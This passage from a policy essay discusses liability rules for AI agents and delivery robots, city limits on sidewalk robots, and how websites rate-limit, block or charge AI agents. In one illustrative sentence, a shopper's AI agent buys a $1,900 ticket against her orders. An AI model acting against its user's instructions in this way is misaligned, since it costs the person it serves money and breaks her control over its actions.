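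TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that the bill would create strict liability by removing arguments about foreseeability and user error. The final text largely avoids this, because defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability and point to other people's fault. The law is easier to criticize for doing too little, because a developer that may not argue that its AI agent acted on its own can make much the same argument by saying that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. The law would stop the concierge company from blaming its software, but the theatre would still have to prove that the company was careless and persuade the court to compensate a purely financial loss.

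### Europe extends product liability to software

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were careful. Its definition of a product includes AI systems and other software, even when provided as an online service, according to IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101* (2024). The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied non-commercially. Software developers count as manufacturers, according to DataGuidance's *EU*. If the manufacturer is outside the European Union, there must still be a business inside it that the victim can claim against, according to EUbusiness.

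The new rules apply to products that reach the market from December 9, 2026, so a delivery robot sold before then stays under the 1985 directive. All 27 member states must write the rules into national law by that date, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*. In June, Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that only about a third of them had published draft laws.

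A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must consider how the manufacturer presents the product. Avride's claim, quoted in the Miami Herald story, that collisions with people and obstacles are "out of the question" could therefore count against the company in a European court. The directive also makes defects easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses or if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

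For AI agents, the directive's main limit is its narrow definition of damage. According to a European Parliament summary, only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury, property damage, or the loss or corruption of data they don't use professionally. Injury includes medically recognized psychological harm. If the woman with the $400,000 injury lived in the European Union, she could claim against the robot's manufacturer without showing that anyone was careless. The theatre would get nothing, because it is a business and lost only sales. A shopper whose AI agent bought a $1,900 ticket against her orders would also get nothing, because she lost only money.

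A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove that someone's fault caused an AI system to do harm. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the directive because it saw no prospect of agreement. Most other liability claims involving AI therefore depend on each country's own law, as Chambers' *The EU's Approach to AI Liability* explains.

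### Strict liability and compulsory insurance

Strict liability and compulsory insurance solve different problems. If the operator were strictly liable, the woman with the $400,000 injury would not have to prove that it was careless with software she can't inspect. But if the operator were bankrupt, she would still get only $130,000. A $400,000 insurance minimum would cover her whole loss, but only if someone was liable for it.

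Strict liability also gives companies a reason to prevent accidents. Josh Kolsrud, a lawyer interviewed about the Perez case in KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026), argued that companies facing large losses "have to fix it." The threat of a negligence claim gives them the same reason, but a weaker one when only the company has the records that would show what went wrong.

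Arizona state senators removed the insurance requirement from a 2018 delivery robot bill, then restored it after Uber's self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, according to Fronteras Desk's *Delivery Robots Will Soon Share Arizona Public Sidewalks*. The usual minimum of $100,000 still looks low, since the Austin cyclist wants more than twice that from Avride.

Insurance also doesn't ensure that anyone learns from an accident. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An Uber delivery bot bumped into her* describes a woman who made about ten phone calls to get somebody to record the malfunction after an Avride robot hit her from behind and scratched her. Avride offered to file a report with its insurer, although she had told the company she wasn't making a claim. Pennsylvania's transportation department collects incident reports, and Avride had sent it one, but few people seem to know that the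 public can file them too.

The main objection to strict liability and compulsory insurance is that they deter useful services. Cycling groups made this argument when New Jersey considered compulsory insurance for e-bikes and scooters. Matt Moore of People for Bikes, quoted in Streetsblog NYC's *Every E-Biker Should Be Worried About NJ's Proposed Insurance Law* (2024), called it unfair to impose the rules for cars on small devices that do much less damage. Debra Kagan, who runs a New Jersey cycling and walking group, warned in Streetsblog USA's *Jersey Lawmakers Pass Proposed Micromobility Insurance Law* (2024) that compulsory insurance would keep more people in their cars. Similarly, if insurance makes small delivery robots too expensive, cars may make the deliveries instead, and a car can do far more harm.

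How much this matters depends on the cost. In an invented example, 1,000 robots each make 5,000 deliveries a year and together cause one $400,000 injury, which works out to eight cents per delivery. A service that can't afford eight cents is probably not worth the harm it does, and if the company doesn't pay, the injured person is subsidizing its customers' deliveries. An insurer with little data, however, might charge a start-up several times as much. Beijing subsidizes high-liability insurance, which is one way to deal with that.

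Governments can also insure the people who might get hurt. New Jersey's e-bike law of January 2026 made cyclists eligible for the state's no-fault injury benefits, according to *Murphy signs sweeping New Jersey e-bike law expanding insurance and licensing rules* (Knapp, 2026). Benefits like these can pay medical bills without a dispute over who was at fault. But they move some of the cost away from the company whose machine caused the injury, and a scheme designed for car crashes may not cover a collision with a robot.

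AI agents are harder to insure than delivery robots. Insurers have less experience with them, and a fault in one popular model could produce thousands of claims on the same day. It would also be unreasonable to make people buy insurance before asking an agent to get them theatre tickets. A more practical rule would require the companies that sell or run AI agents to carry insurance, and only for riskier work such as making large payments.

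Strict liability for financial losses would need limits as well. An AI agent that finds its user a cheaper hotel takes a booking from the first hotel, and nobody should have to pay for that. The theatre has a much better claim, because it lost its sales when the website crashed. A statute could cover losses like the theatre's by making companies strictly liable when their AI agents put a service out of action, while excluding losses from ordinary competition.

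## Who gives way when people and machines share a space

The threat of paying damages gives companies a reason to prevent injuries and crashed websites. It does much less to prevent crowding, because a dozen robots on one block can get in everybody's way without doing harm that a court would compensate. Traffic law doesn't cap the number of pedestrians on a sidewalk, and a cap has seldom been necessary, since each person can be in only one place and usually has somewhere else to go. But a company can send out as many robots as it can afford, and a developer can start thousands of copies of an AI agent in a morning, so somebody has to decide how many to let in and whether to charge for access.

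### Chicago's hundred robots

Chicago's City Council approved a pilot for delivery robots in 2022. By March 2026 Coco and Serve were running about 100 of them, according to Hoodline's *Chicago Alderman Blocks Delivery Robot Expansion After Backlash* (2026). City departments and the council oversee the companies' permits, and the pilot can't continue past May 2027 unless the council acts.

Aldermen, the members of the council, can also hold up expansion in their own wards. Daniel La Spata, who represents the 1st Ward, held an online meeting in February and then surveyed residents. About 83 percent of those who replied strongly disagreed with letting the robots expand, so he refused to allow it. He did let Coco keep its small area east of Wood Street. People who dislike the robots were probably more likely to reply, so the survey is a poor guide to what the whole ward thinks.

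A hundred robots is not many for a city the size of Chicago, but they cause trouble when they bunch up, as Coco's did at the end of August. CBS News' *Video of Coco delivery robot swarm in Lincoln Park goes viral* (2026) called it a "swarm". Only a tiny citywide cap would have prevented that. A cap for each block might have, but the city would need live location data from the companies to enforce it, whereas it can enforce a citywide cap by counting permits.

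In the Arizona campus study, about one robot pass in 15 led to a close encounter with somebody. At that rate, 15 robots an hour on a busy corner would cause about one encounter an hour, and 150 would cause about ten. The true number would probably rise faster, because robots also block each other. Camron Bridgford, a consultant who worked on a robot pilot in four cities, saw two robots in a standoff in Miami until one backed out, according to Next City's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?* (2026).

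Santa Monica, a much smaller city than Chicago, has between 50 and 100 robots, all from Coco. The official who manages its programme told Next City that complaints were infrequent. This suggests that a sizeable fleet doesn't always cause a backlash, though people complain to a city only if they know it is in charge.

### A pause in Glendale and a call for a British ban

The city council of Glendale, next to Los Angeles, voted 3–2 in 2026 to suspend delivery robots while it wrote rules for them. Restaurant Business' *California city presses pause on food delivery robots* reports that some council members didn't know how many robots there were or who ran them. One had seen a robot with a missing wheel blocking an accessible ramp. Serve had been operating robots there since January 2025, and the city had neither safety standards for them nor a law against them.

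Mayor Ara Najarian called the moratorium "a knee-jerk reaction" and wanted the city to study the robots first. He had a point, since a simple registration rule would have told the council how many robots there were and whose they were. But a company that can operate without rules has little reason to help a city write them quickly, and a pause gives it one. Serve responded by moving its robots to nearby parts of Los Angeles, so the moratorium may have made the sidewalks there busier.

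In Britain, the walking charity Living Streets called in October 2026 for an outright ban on delivery robots. Business Matters' *Living Streets calls for ban on delivery robots as trials spread* (2026) lists seven towns and cities where the group says robots already operate, with London, Nottingham and Stockton-on-Tees soon to follow. Living Streets cited a YouGov poll in which 60 percent of people said the robots should not be on pavements, but it did not give the sample size or dates. Miki Kuusi, the chief executive of Deliveroo, which was about to start using Coco's robots, replied that such fears are easy to have in theory but that on real streets the robots "blend in". They may well blend in at first, while there are few of them.

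Living Streets also complained that the national government had not approved the existing trials. The transport department answered that robots are operated in partnership with local councils. It plans to use a bill before Parliament to create a legal route for new trials, but says local leaders will decide whether to hold a trial and how it should work.

### States grant permission and cities manage the pavement

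American states have often done this the other way round. A legislature authorizes robots throughout the state, and cities then have to cope with them on sidewalks of very different widths. Some states let cities opt out. Tennessee gives robots the rights of pedestrians or cyclists but allows local bans, and Clemens lists Knoxville among the smaller cities that have banned them outright. Jackson, Wyoming, has also banned them.

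A local ban on robots seems inconsistent with giving them the role of pedestrians, because no city could ban human pedestrians from its sidewalks. The ban makes more sense if the role is only a set of traffic rules that applies wherever robots are allowed. A city can then decide separately whether to allow robots, without rewriting the rules on yielding.

Clemens warns that conflicting rules in different states slow adoption, and different rules in every city would presumably be worse. A company can't sensibly build one robot for Glendale and another for Los Angeles, so it is better for the state or Congress to set the rules on brakes, insurance, identifying plates and the duty to yield. But a wide boulevard can take more robots than a five-foot sidewalk outside a school, so one state limit wouldn't suit both. It seems better to let cities set the numbers, hours and routes but require them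 to give reasons, so that a city can't use a cap of one robot to get around a state law that permits robots.

### Charging robots for the sidewalk

Bridgford told Next City that missing sidewalks and poor curb ramps were the biggest structural barriers in the pilots. Residents asked why the city was worrying about robots when their children could not walk safely to school. Washington, D.C., and West Hollywood are now working with companies to find sidewalk defects and raise money. Some Glendale council members also saw licensing as a source of revenue.

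If a city charged 20 cents per delivery, 100 robots each making 5,000 deliveries a year would bring in $100,000. That would pay for some sidewalk repairs, but not for rebuilding all the city's sidewalks. A per-delivery charge also discourages companies from sending robots on nearly worthless errands, whereas a flat annual fee encourages them to use each robot as much as possible. It would be better to reserve the money for repairs, because a council that needs robot fees for its general budget has a reason to allow more robots than residents want.

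The robots' data may be worth as much to the city as the fee. A crack that stops a small-wheeled robot can also stop a wheelchair, so a map of where robots get stuck would show the city where to start repairs. Sidewalk robot companies need the permits more than Waymo and its competitors do, and Next City says the robot companies have also been more willing to give cities data.

### Counting automated visitors

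Websites also have a crowding problem. On June 3, 2026, Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, announced that automated requests had overtaken human ones. According to IBM's *The web’s top user?*, Cloudflare's public tracker showed shares of 57.6 percent for bots and 42.4 percent for people. By September, Cloudflare was telling customers in *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) that more than half the traffic reaching sites on its network was automated.

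Those figures count requests for web pages. By default, the tracker leaves out images, scripts, fonts and direct exchanges between programs, according to Cloudflare's *Glossary*. Leaving these out can greatly raise bots' share of the total. When a person opens a news story, her browser might request the page and then 40 images and other files, while a bot might request only the page. Each has requested one page, but she has made 41 requests in all and the bot has made one. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), which uses Cloudflare's own data, counted all requests and found that bots made only 34.8 percent of them in June and 35.5 percent from July to September.

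Neither number measures how many visitors there were. An IBM researcher pointed out that a person who asks an AI agent one question may set off 20 searches, and one search engine's crawler can visit millions of pages with nobody waiting for any of them. Cloudflare also has to guess which requests are automated, which it does by giving each one a score and counting those below 30 as bots. TechnologyChecker noticed that the bot share jumped by about two points on the same day, September 24, in the United States, Germany and Singapore, which looks more like a change in the scoring than in what people or machines did.

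Most bots are not AI agents acting for a user. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear's *Content Independence Day, one year on* describes the halfway mark as a threshold for "agent traffic", but its figure covers all non-human traffic. According to TechnologyChecker, visits directed by a user made up 3.7 percent of AI companies' crawling from July to September, while collecting training data made up 47.6 percent. The 3.7 percent may leave out AI agents that work inside a user's own browser, because they are easy to mistake for the user. So the figures show that websites serve a lot of machines, but not that AI agents have started to outnumber shoppers.

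### Four ways to make software wait

A website can't tell an AI agent to stand aside on the pavement, but it has several tools that do a similar job.

The mildest is a rate limit. The server counts the requests from each account or internet address and refuses any above a set number within a fixed period. People rarely reach the limit because they can't click fast enough. It works badly when many users' AI agents send requests from one developer's servers. If the site allows that developer 60 requests a minute and 600 people are using its product, each of them gets one request every ten minutes. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) describes a partial remedy, a "Hashed User ID" that lets a site act on one account behind a shared AI agent. A hash is a code that a program calculates from other data, so the site can recognize the same account again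 without seeing the name on it.

Blocking AI agents is the online equivalent of Glendale's moratorium. In July Cloudflare (2026) divided AI visitors into those that index pages for search, those that collect training data, and those that act for a person in real time. It announced that from September 15, on sites new to its network, it would block the last two by default on pages with ads. It reasoned that an ad signals that the owner wanted a human to see the page. Owners can change the setting, but many people never change a default, and more than a fifth of the web uses Cloudflare. One company's default may therefore keep out more AI agents than most laws could.

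Some sites instead reserve a page for people and test visitors to find out who is human. The familiar test is a puzzle with distorted letters or photographs of traffic lights. Cloudflare is moving from a single test to monitoring the whole visit, including how the cursor moves. This is harder for software to cheat, but people who control their computers by voice or with a single switch may not move a cursor in the ordinary way, and could be mistaken for software.

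The last method is a toll. Lohe, Ridgely and Papper describe one that uses a protocol called x402 in *Announcing the Monetization Gateway*. The AI agent requests a page, and the server replies with a "payment required" code, a price and where to send the money. The AI agent pays, usually in a digital currency tied to the dollar, and repeats the request with proof of payment. The server then sends the page. Amazon's cloud business made the same kind of charging generally available two weeks before Cloudflare opened its waiting list, according to InfoQ's *Cloudflare and AWS Embed x402 Agent Payments at the Edge* (2026). A toll is a fair way to tell a shopper's AI agent from a scraper because, at one cent a page, an AI agent that reads 30 pages to compare lamps costs its user 30 cents, while a scraper that copies a million pages pays $10,000. Southern (2026), in *Cloudflare CEO Likens AI Agent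 Optimization To A New Version Of SEO*, adds that sites may charge AI agents less when they explain their visits, although a site would have trouble checking the explanation.

### A thousand tickets

Laws that allow robots on sidewalks usually require them to yield to people. The same rule for the web would let AI agents go wherever their users may go, provided the agents yield to human visitors.

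Suppose a theatre sells 1,000 concert tickets, one to each buyer. Eight hundred people try to buy by hand, and another 5,000 each send an AI agent. If the theatre serves the fastest buyers first, and the agents are faster, the people buying by hand get nothing. If agents must yield to people buying by hand, all 800 of those people get a ticket, and 200 tickets remain for the 5,000 who sent agents. The theatre could also hold a lottery in which each person has one entry, whether they enter by hand or through an agent.

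| Rule | Tickets for the 800 buying by hand | Tickets for the 5,000 using AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest first | 0 | 1,000 (a 20% chance each) |
| AI agents yield to people | 800 (certain) | 200 (a 4% chance each) |
| One lottery entry per person | About 138 (a 17% chance each) | About 862 (a 17% chance each) |

The yielding rule does badly here because waiting does more harm to the machine's user. A robot that waits for a woman in a wheelchair delivers somebody's noodles a few seconds late, but an AI agent that waits for 800 people to finish buying probably leaves its user without a concert ticket. The agents' 5,000 users are people too, and the rule puts them last because they used agents instead of buying the tickets themselves.

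Some of the 5,000 people using AI agents could not have bought tickets by hand. Say that 100 of them rely on an agent because they are blind or can't use a mouse quickly enough for a busy sale. Under the yielding rule about four of them would get tickets, compared with 17 in the lottery. Once everybody understands the rule, the other 4,900 have a reason to buy by hand next time. If they all did, 5,700 people would be ahead of the 100 who can't switch, and the 1,000 tickets would sell out before any of those 100 got one.

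The theatre could exempt disabled users, but then they would have to prove their disability just to buy a ticket, and other people would lie. With the lottery, nobody has to be asked. Yielding is still useful during the sale. If the server is overloaded, it can answer people's requests first and make the AI agents wait half a minute, as long as nobody loses their place in the draw because of the wait.

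Unlike the yielding rule, the lottery requires the theatre to count people. If the 5,000 AI agents belong to five ticket resellers with 1,000 each, only 805 people want the 1,000 tickets, and everyone can have one. But if the theatre mistakes each AI agent for a separate person, the five resellers will win about 862 tickets. Signed requests would not reveal the mistake, since they identify the developer's service. A hashed ID would help only if each reseller had a single account. The theatre could print names on the tickets and check them at the door, which works but inconveniences everyone, including anybody who falls ill and wants to give a ticket to a friend. If the theatre can't count people at all, making AI agents yield may be the least bad rule, with another way to get tickets for people who can't use the website.

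### What platforms and users can fairly ask

Platforms have a reasonable complaint about costs. Rijo reports Cloudflare's argument that websites bear nearly all of the problems AI agents cause, even though they see only the agent and never the person using it. Lohe and colleagues add that one agent can do a whole team's work around the clock, so a subscription priced for one person no longer covers what the agent uses. A site that relies on advertising also earns nothing from a visitor that doesn't look at ads.

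Cloudflare also makes the best short case for users. An AI agent "has a paying human on the other end", according to *Building an open Agentic Internet*, so a site that blocks the agent blocks a customer. Cloudflare sells tools for blocking AI agents and for selling to them, so it gains from both arguments, but they don't really conflict. A user can fairly ask a site not to turn her away merely because she sent software, even if the site fairly asks her to pay for what the software uses.

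How far a site should be able to go beyond that depends on what it sells. A theatre earns the same from a ticket whether a person or an agent buys it, so once it can control traffic and resellers, it has little reason to prefer people who buy by hand. A store like Amazon, which wanted to keep out Perplexity's Comet, also makes money from what customers notice on the way to the checkout. A newspaper may have nothing to sell except its readers' attention. For a newspaper, charging an agent a few cents seems fairer than blocking it, because the reader still gets her story and the paper gets paid. Cloudflare's system for charging agents was still in a closed beta for American sellers this autumn, so a small paper may only be able to block them for now.
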